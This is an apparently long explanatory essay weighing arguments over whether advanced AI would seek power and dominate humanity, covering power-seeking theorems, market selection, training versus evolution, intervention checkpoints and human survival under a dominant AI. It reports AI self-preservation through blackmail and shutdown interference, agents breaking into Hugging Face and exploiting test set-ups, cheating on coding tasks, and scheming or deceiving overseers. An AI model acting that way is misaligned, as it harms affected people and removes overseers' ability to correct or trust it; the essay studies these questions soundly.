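They define an agent's power in a given situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

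POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the situation and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in it now. *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from that point on. *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits. E means the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average, while a single outcome is worth 1/2. The action that keeps three outcomes available therefore gives the agent more power than the action that leads to only one.

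Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost can do nothing more, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's score. The researchers conclude that an agent seeking the highest average reward over the long run would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could.

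The proof covers only agents that always make the best possible choice, in a fully observable world with a finite number of situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many agents that choose less than perfectly, provided that changing some setting would redirect them from one outcome to another. But an agent can keep its options open without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power also take it from others, though they conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

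### How much the theorem predicts

The figure of three quarters assumes that an AI is equally likely to value each of the four outcomes most, but companies do not choose an AI's goals at random. If training made it 95 per cent likely that a machine valued obeying a shutdown order above everything else, it would have a reason to resist in only 5 per cent of cases, however many other outcomes there were. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Their theorem does not establish whether training can be that reliable, which is an engineering question.

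The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random, and still found less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. In his analysis, rational agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their current desires and leave less to chance. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks the tendencies he did find give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, argues that the convergence thesis depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He concluded that neither of the two leading accounts he examined supports the frightening version of the thesis.

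Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim helps much in predicting what an agent will do. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which of its options would give it more power. For example, wealth and political office each make things possible that the other does not. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

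| First action leaves open | Second action leaves open | Goals favouring the first | Goals favouring the second | Goals favouring neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| A, B | C, D | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A, B, C, D | D | 75% | 0% | 25% |

In the second case, counting outcomes gives no prediction. In the last case, the first action makes every outcome available, as absolute power would, so no goal gives the machine a reason to refuse it.

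Obedience from weak AI systems is only limited evidence about what stronger ones would do. A weak AI that people can easily stop has good reason to obey them, because it would lose a conflict and might be switched off. A stronger AI with the same goals might have reason to resist.

Even an agent that would benefit from power may not try to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it achieve its goals. A stolen million pounds would help most people achieve their goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. Similarly, an AI might value power and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would do so anyway. Russell's point about omitted goals is one reason to fear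 that it might, but it doesn't show how likely this is.

### Selection by the market

LeCun and Zador's argument assumes that AI systems will not go through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that they will. He draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who showed that selection can occur even without DNA, as long as individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies will adapt them to different jobs, base new systems on old ones, and copy the most successful designs most often.

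He expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, which could become common even if no engineer wants them. A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its own never to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies may copy it. Companies that insist on careful human supervision will also lose business to those that don't.

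A small advantage would be enough for the looser rule to spread. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems have it, and companies copy those systems 10 per cent more often than the others in each generation. Systems with the looser rule would make up half of the total after about 48 generations, or four years if there were a new generation every month. But if customers abandoned such systems after a few scandals, so that companies copied them 10 per cent less often than the others, fewer than one in 10,000 systems would have the looser rule after the same time. The outcome depends on what customers, companies and regulators reward.

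Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can select for obedience and gentleness, and engineers can usually foresee some effects of a change, whereas random mutation involves no foresight. Engineers also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, so AI development does not follow separate family lines as closely as most biological evolution does. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

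Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, also distinguish breeding under human control from an "ecosystem" in which AI systems evolve in an open environment. They think humans could lose control even of breeding. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders of complex AI can only test its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, an ability that could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

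Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but breeders also got results they had not wanted. By selecting for flat faces, they produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. A company that selects AIs for useful behaviour might likewise get some that only appear useful. Hendrycks points out that appearing useful would also help a product sell.

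Boudry's deeper objection is that "goal" means something different for animals than for AI. Evolved animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while an AI has narrow targets for particular tasks and does nothing until someone gives it one. This weakens the idea that greater intelligence will produce animal drives, but it is less effective against Russell's example, which assumes only that a robot has been told to fetch coffee. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, since a virus can do great damage without wanting anything.

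### What AI systems have done

Disputes about what would make an AI seek power are about cause and effect, so evidence should help settle them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to compare the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts. For instance, LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable.

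Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic had AI models from several companies work as email assistants in fictional firms. In the best-known test, each model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. In tests by other researchers, some models interfered with attempts to switch them off before they had finished a task.

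Critics object that these situations were artificial. The researchers supplied the secret and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work. A model might also recognise the test as fiction and continue the story as human writers would. Boudry thinks the model only appears to deceive, just as an AI that declares its love only appears to be romantic. But he admits that the appearance can be worrying enough, and blackmail would harm the executive whatever was happening inside the model. The tests show that models can produce this behaviour without anyone asking for it, but not that they have a lasting wish to survive.

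In July 2026, AI agents did real harm outside a laboratory when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their computer-security skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

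If METR is right, the agents had acquired a goal that OpenAI did not intend, and they attacked another company to achieve it. This is evidence for Russell's view that a machine can cause harm through a badly specified objective without any instinct to dominate. It also counts against LeCun and Zador's assurance that AI will serve whatever goals people set for it. The incident is also relevant to whether AI systems would cooperate with one another, since hundreds of these agents did so against their makers' wishes.

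The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek dominance. METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, and its interpretation is that they wanted to know how a test was scored, which is very different from wanting to rule people. An agent with such a limited goal could stop once it had its answer, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal, such as gaining as much computing power as possible, might never have enough. The attack on Hugging Face is not evidence that the agents had an open-ended goal.

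## Does it matter that humans design and train AI?

People build AI systems, choose their training data and supply their electricity. Gorillas had no such influence over humans, and this difference is the strongest objection to the comparison with other species. If people can shape an AI's motives before it becomes powerful, it might not treat them the way humans have treated other animals. The dispute is about how reliably people can do this.

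### What developers can do that gorillas could not

In a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far more power over an AI than parents have over a child. Parents can set an example, reward and punish, but they can't adjust a child's brain directly. Developers can do something close to this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce those errors. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes and disputes Belrose and Pope's main points in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

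Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, wiping the AI's memory each time so that it can't adapt to the test. If an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, Belrose and Pope expect that further training would break up the plan, because the parameters involved could be used to improve the AI's performance instead. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent.

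Byrnes finds much of this plausible for AI trained like today's language models, but he expects the most powerful systems to learn continuously, as brains do. Earlier test results would then be in doubt as soon as the AI learned anything new. Continuous learning also doesn't always remove hidden aims, since a person can keep a secret desire for years while still learning. Byrnes adds that some people would not use an easy way to control AI even if one existed. Someone desperate to win a war or get rich might build an AI that pursued that goal just as hard.

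LeCun puts more weight on design than on training. Russell quotes him as saying that AIs won't have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". If the case for instrumental convergence is right, leaving those emotions out would not be enough. But designers can also give an AI a strong preference for obeying a shutdown order, which nobody could do to early humans.

### Domesticated animals

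If people can choose a creature's motives, dogs and cattle may be a better comparison for AI than gorillas. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents of each generation only for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, and 35 per cent in the twentieth, were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. Some foxes also had floppy ears or patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. However, other researchers later found that some of these traits predated the experiment.

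The foxes show that selecting for friendly behaviour can produce animals that really are friendly. But a fox can't work out what its breeder wants and act tame to pass the test, while an advanced AI might. Domesticated animals are also less intelligent than the people who breed them. A bull can kill a farmer, but it can't plan how to evade fences, vets and slaughterhouses. Gorillas did not make the more capable species they face, and dogs were bred by a species more capable than they are, so neither case is a precedent for people making something more capable than themselves.

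### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's own proposal also depends on people designing the machine. In *Human Compatible*, he suggests building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because if they wanted to, that would be evidence that it was about to do something they did not want.

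In 2017 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea as a game between a robot and a human. As a simple example, suppose a machine has a plan worth 10 to people if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the machine thinks the plan is good with probability *p*. Acting at once has an expected value of 10 × (2*p* − 1). The machine can instead ask a person, who gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and shut down if the person objects. Asking has an expected value of 10 × (*p* − *e*), so it is better whenever *e* is less than 1 − *p*.

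| Machine's confidence in its plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who errs 5% of the time | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

The machine checks with a person only while it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This does no harm if its confidence is justified. But if it becomes 99 per cent sure of a mistaken account of what people want, it will ignore their objections just when they matter most. Russell's proposal therefore makes the problem easier, because people no longer have to write down everything they value, but they still have to give the machine a way of learning that doesn't make it confident in a wrong answer.

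### Contraception and the goals of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that developers can give an AI the goals they intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training with natural selection. Selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it did not make people want as many descendants as possible. It gave them desires, including the desire for sex, that usually led to children in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Contraception allowed people to satisfy that desire without having children, and many chose to. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children to replace the population.

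Training could similarly give an AI motives that produce high-scoring behaviour during training but very different behaviour once it has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, had already used this comparison to argue that good behaviour in present models gives little reassurance about more advanced ones. Squirrels don't use birth control, but that tells us almost nothing about what they would do if they were clever enough to invent it. He also expects an advanced AI to understand very well what people want, but argues that this doesn't mean it will care, just as people can understand evolution without trying to have as many descendants as possible.

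Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. Pope and Belrose had claimed that human values are easy for an AI to learn and to base its decisions on. They therefore expected developers to produce an aligned AI before producing one capable of destroying civilisation.

### Is evolution a good model of training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training differs too much from evolution for one to tell us anything about the other. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields at once and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often point to the sudden rise of humans. Pope's essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

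Pope attributes that rise to cumulative culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. In the same time, evolution makes one adjustment to the species' genes. In most animals, nearly everything an individual has learned dies with it. Pope estimates that once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't throw away a trained model after every small adjustment, so he thinks AI can't get a similar speedup from starting to preserve what it learns. He accepts that AI could still improve quickly if it sought out its own training data or did AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has begun to speed up such research.

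Pope also rejects the example of contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares treat modern people as if natural selection had trained them in one environment and they had then moved to another. But each person's brain learns from birth in the modern world, so Pope considers ancestral and modern humans the products of two different training runs. By contrast, an AI that goes from training into use is the same trained system in a new situation.

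Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution can change a brain only through genes, which hold far less information than the brain does, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think training an AI is more like raising a child than like evolution. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to agree. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, and wrote the essay in reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world.

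Byrnes had already questioned that comparison. He thinks children absorb the values around them largely because evolution gave them innate drives to fit in and care about others. Nobody knows exactly how those drives work, so developers can't simply copy them into an AI.

Belrose and Pope also dispute an argument for hidden goals that does not rely on evolution. Carlsmith argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well during training to gain power later, whereas an honest AI would need fairly specific goals to do as well. Since more goals would lead to scheming than to honesty, he saw some reason to expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks only memorise their training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on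 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. Almost every rule that fits those 992 sums gives wrong answers to the rest, but the network learned to add.

Networks that only memorise their training data do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding a network for failing on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but less than 53 per cent accurate on new data, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Ordinary training produced a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data. As with the theorem about random goals, counting the possible outcomes is therefore a poor guide to which one training will produce.

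The critics are right that contraception can't show that alignment is "vanishingly unlikely". It is one example from a process that differs from training in important ways, and it shows only that selecting for a result can produce minds that want something else. But Pope goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use evolution even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, since the causes are never quite the same.

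Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour in training does not reveal which goal an AI has learned. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this without appealing to evolution, in an experiment published in 2022. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training. Placing the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

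The fix was easy because the researchers knew which two goals to tell apart and could move the coin. To tell a loyal AI from one that is waiting for a chance to take power, developers would have to see what the AI does with a real chance. But they can safely give it only a simulated chance, and Soares expects an advanced AI to notice the difference.

Barnett and colleagues object that this kind of suspicion could apply to anyone. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be absurd to think so without specific evidence. This is a good argument against claiming that today's AI systems are secretly plotting. But we trust coworkers partly because we know a great deal about how people behave and why. We know much less about why an AI acts kindly, and it has been trained on millions of examples to seem friendly.

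Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from present systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are rare, and that they are human faults rather than signs of an alien mind. Their reply weakens the claim that AI motives are alien, but it isn't very reassuring, because a human tyrant with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous.

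### Chances to notice trouble and switch it off

Even if training fails, people might still stop a dangerous AI before it could do irreversible harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They list five points at which people could step in:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all
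- keeping control of the resources it needs
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy
- denying it access to weapons of mass destruction
- switching it off.

Pinker's advice about an all-powerful and malevolent computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that people would then turn the computers off. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans because it would depend on them for power and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen. But people still clear forests, so dependence of this kind might keep some humans alive without giving them any control.

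Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after the creation of a superintelligence would work. (They are mostly philosophers, though one of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Switching it off might also do enormous damage if power grids and banks relied on it. Russell compares the idea that people could "just switch it off" to the idea that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, simply by putting the stones in the right places.

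They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if people recognised the danger in time and agreed to stop. Developers still understand little of what happens inside their models, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, but no leading laboratory joined it.

This reply shows that a superintelligence would be very hard to stop once it was established. It is less convincing about the years before that, when an AI might be dangerous but still beatable. Barnett and colleagues compare such an AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. Engineers made cars and planes safer by correcting faults in one version after another, and Barnett and colleagues think OpenAI has done the same with its language models. They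 expect people to keep correcting AI as it gains power.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that these corrections will stop being possible once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity if it tried, and that the methods used to align it must therefore work "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change would be so abrupt. But gradual progress would help only if the early faults resembled the later ones, and obedience from weak systems is limited evidence that they would.

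Having many checkpoints can also create false confidence. Suppose there are five, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous AI. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI can deceive everyone responsible for the checkpoints, the chance that all five fail is at least 10 per cent.

Small AI failures might give people time to learn. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expects AI systems to have smaller failures before any that could cause extinction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will develop or how it will fail. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of warning Shah expected, but it helps only if people find and fix the cause.

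### A baby and its mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in 2025 that people might influence a more intelligent AI by giving it something like a maternal instinct. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby influencing its mother. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing argument that engineers should build obedience and empathy into an AI's design.

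A baby influences its mother because she cares about it, even though it can't punish or stop her, so Hinton's example supports the view that an AI's motives matter more than its intelligence. But mothers have those motives because ancestors who neglected their children left fewer descendants. An AI has no such history, so developers would have to train it to care about people, and they would again face the problem of knowing whether they had succeeded. A baby also can't decide where the family lives or how its mother spends her money. An AI with maternal feelings might likewise keep people safe and comfortable while making all the important decisions itself, and in this example humanity would not outgrow its dependence as a baby does.

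### What happened in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems that carry out research themselves had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were assigned. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that developers can study and correct AI far more easily than parents or breeders can change a living creature. It also shows that AI can help make AI safe. But somebody first had to identify the ten failures, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed or that an AI is hiding.

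Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. The company knows more about the model than outsiders do, but it was also judging its own product. The rating is evidence against the claim that current methods always produce dangerous AI, but it is much weaker grounds for confidence about a system that people could no longer stop.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The company found a fault and held back a valuable product, as defenders of checkpoints would expect. But its training had not produced a model that reliably stayed within those limits, and the tests caught the fault because it appeared while people were watching.

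Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says there is no plan for aligning superintelligence. This is consistent with Anthropic's "low" rating, which applies to a model that people can still correct and switch off. AI systems that do research might help find a plan, but they could be misaligned themselves, so people would need a way to check their work. Soares also expects that as developers better understand how AI works, they will learn how to make it more powerful before they learn how to align it. If he is right, they would have to avoid using some of what they learned until safety research caught up.

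## Would humans survive under a dominant AI?

If an AI took control of the world, people might still survive. Humans dominate most of the planet's land, yet most other species are still alive. A dominant species can destroy others, but whether it does depends on what it needs and whether it has a reason to hold back.

### Living beside a stronger species

Ecologists describe several relations between species, and each would arise between an AI and people under different conditions. In competition, both sides need the same scarce resource. An AI would compete with people if it wanted more energy than it could get without taking their farmland or fuel. It could then displace them without attacking anyone, as one species can displace another by outcompeting it for a shared resource (competitive exclusion). A more capable AI could push people aside more easily, but it could also more easily get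 energy elsewhere, such as from deserts or space. We therefore can't predict from its capability alone which it would do.

Humans are indifferent to most species, including nearly all plankton. Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy* that serious accounts of the danger from AI concern indifference, not malevolence. But an AI's indifference harms people only if its projects reach places people depend on. An AI whose only goal was to play perfect Go might need just a few data centres and harm no one. An AI that kept expanding would be harmless only for a while. If its machines covered 0.01 per cent of the world's land and doubled in area every year, they would cover about a tenth of it after ten years and all of it less than four years later.

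Mutual benefit would give an AI a reason to keep people alive. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and usually spare the young, which they could easily kill. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of attempts when among the monkeys, but in only 25 per cent when alone. A wolf that attacked a young monkey would probably lose this advantage, because the herd would flee or drive it off. An AI would have a similar reason for restraint as long as people ran its power stations better or more cheaply than its own machines could.

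Domestication keeps useful species alive, but gives their keepers control over them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, but there are now more than a billion cattle. An AI might likewise keep people for work, research or company, and decide how many there were and who had children. This would last only while the AI wanted something it could not get more easily without them.

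When a stronger species protects a weaker one, it gives something up so that the weaker one can live. An AI would do this only if it cared about people or obeyed someone who did.

### How mountain gorillas recovered

Protection has saved the mountain gorilla so far. It lives only in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in the nearby forests of Bwindi and Sarambwe.

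| Census | Virunga Mountains | Bwindi and Sarambwe |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | – |
| 1981 | 254 | – |
| 1989 | 320 | – |
| 2003 | 380 | – |
| 2010 and 2011 | 480 | 400 |
| 2015–16 and 2018 | 604 | 459 |

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) gives the counts up to 2003. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) gives the Virunga figure for 2010, and UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* gives the rest. The latest two counts add up to 1,063. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan official said that preliminary results from a new census showed further growth, but the final figures were not yet available.

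Robbins and colleagues found that ordinary conservation did not stop gorillas in the Virunga range from declining. Rangers patrolled the whole range, with more than 50 staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, and removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Gorillas that had grown used to people also had guards near each group all day and vets who treated wounds and infections. Between 1967 and 2008 these gorillas increased by 4.1 per cent a year, while the others declined by 0.7 per cent a year. At those rates, 100 gorillas would become 334 in thirty years with the extra care and 81 without it.

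Veterinary care explained up to 40 per cent of the difference, and better protection from poachers probably explained most of the rest. The gorillas were not assigned to the two kinds of care at random, but Robbins and colleagues found no sign that food supply or group size explained the difference. A later study of the gorillas' parasites, *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*, also attributes almost all the population's growth to the groups used to people.

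Tourism paid for much of this work. Nearly 20,000 people visited Rwanda's gorillas in 2008 and brought in about $8 million. Robbins and colleagues think the gorillas survived the region's wars partly because local people and all the warring parties recognised the value of tourism. The people protecting the gorillas also benefited from doing so, which made the protection easier to sustain.

Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas but live at lower altitudes, have fared much worse. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) reports that their numbers have fallen by about 60 per cent in twenty years, to fewer than 7,000. Poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict caused the decline. A dominant AI might likewise look after some people and neglect others. The mountain gorillas' guards mainly protected them from other humans. Similarly, in a world with many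 AI systems, people might need some that were willing and able to restrain the rest.

### Trade with a more capable partner

People might also survive by being useful. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This principle, comparative advantage, works because each party can concentrate on the task for which it gives up the least other output.

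Suppose an AI can produce 100 circuit designs or inspect 10 pipelines in an hour, while a person can produce one design or inspect five pipelines. The AI is faster at both tasks, but it gives up ten designs for each pipeline it inspects, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design.

The person and the AI both work for two hours. Without trade, each spends one hour on inspections and one hour on designs. With trade, the person does ten inspections and trades five of them to the AI for four designs each. The AI spends half an hour doing another five inspections itself and the rest of its time on designs.

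| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 designs, 10 inspections | 130 designs, 10 inspections |
| Person | 1 design, 5 inspections | 20 designs, 5 inspections |

The AI and the person both end up with more designs and as many inspections as before. But the AI would never give more than ten designs for an inspection, because it could do the inspection itself by making ten fewer designs. This limits how much the person can earn.

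If the AI can run another robot for $1 an hour, and a person inspects pipelines half as fast as the robot, the person's work is worth at most 50 cents an hour to the AI, or $5 for a ten-hour day. Both sides would still gain from trade at a slightly lower wage. But if food and a room cost $10 a day, the person could not live on that wage. Cheaper robots would push the wage down further, and an AI that bought up land could push up the price of food.

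Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that every worker continues to exist. It also leaves out the option of taking what the weaker side has. He writes that Europeans could sometimes get richer by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, because the land could be worth more than its owners' labour. If solar panels on the land that feeds one person would earn $20 a day, and that person's work was worth $5 a day, an AI that cared nothing for people or their property rights would lose $15 a day by leaving them the land.

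### Horses and ants

Machines replaced working horses when they could do the same work more cheaply. *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Railways had already replaced horses for long journeys, but horses still pulled carts and ploughs until engines took over that work. By 1924, fewer than two million were left. Clark notes that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million in 1960.

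People have protections that horses lacked. A horse's owner decides whether it breeds, while people can have children without an employer's permission. People also own land and savings, and can vote to tax machines and share out the money. These protections could support someone whose work was worth nothing, but only if whoever held power kept respecting them.

Pessimists sometimes say that AI won't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, thinks this misunderstands why people don't hire ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day, which is probably less than human cleaners would charge. Meat ants might strip a carcass of 1.5 kilograms in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could also clean pipes from the inside, or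 leave a house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't explain a job to ants or promise them anything in return. An AI could talk to humans, so this obstacle would not arise. She accepts that ants can do things people cannot, whereas AI might eventually do everything that people can. But she thinks AI could become very powerful long before then, and that people might remain useful in many small ways in the meantime.

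Grace makes a good case that some trade would continue, but not that people could earn enough from it to live on. The AI could pay people to move out of its way, for example, but only while they had somewhere else to go. Ants have done very well without trading with humans, and in 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there were about 20 quadrillion of them. But humans would be much harder for an expanding AI to overlook, because ants can live under a pavement, while farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land.

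### The cost of sparing humanity

An AI with no use for people might still leave them the Earth because it would lose so little by doing so. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches our planet. In his essay, written to rebut this argument, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, and calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy supply by about 0.000000045 per cent.

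He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would need a reason to pay. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, it would cover fewer than three billion payments, and there are far more than three billion things he could buy. Sparing humanity would likewise take few of the AI's resources, but that would help only if the AI wanted humans to survive.

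Yudkowsky expects an AI to want so much energy partly because, if one escaped to the woods and lived quietly off one solar panel, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. Training on difficult problems also rewards persistence. In a computer-security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the machine it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up, used it to start a new copy of the machine and had the copy print the answer. Like the break-in at Hugging Face, this shows how persistently an AI may pursue a goal, but not that its goals will be unlimited.

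In a 2023 online exchange with Soares, Paul Christiano gave a better argument for expecting an AI to spare humans. He said that if an AI cared about people even very slightly, that might be enough, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. Soares doubted that an AI with such slight concern would care about people as they are and what they want. It might, for example, be satisfied with preserving a few humans, or records of them. Christiano's argument is a good answer to the comparison with Arnault because it supplies the missing reason for an AI to give up those resources. But it works only if training has given the AI at least a little of the right kind of concern.

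Sparing humanity would also demand much more of the AI at first. A newly dominant AI would have only the Earth to build on, and would want some of the land that people use. It might also see a risk that people would fight back or build a rival. Disarming them could remove that risk without killing anyone, but it would take effort, and the AI would have to keep watch afterwards.

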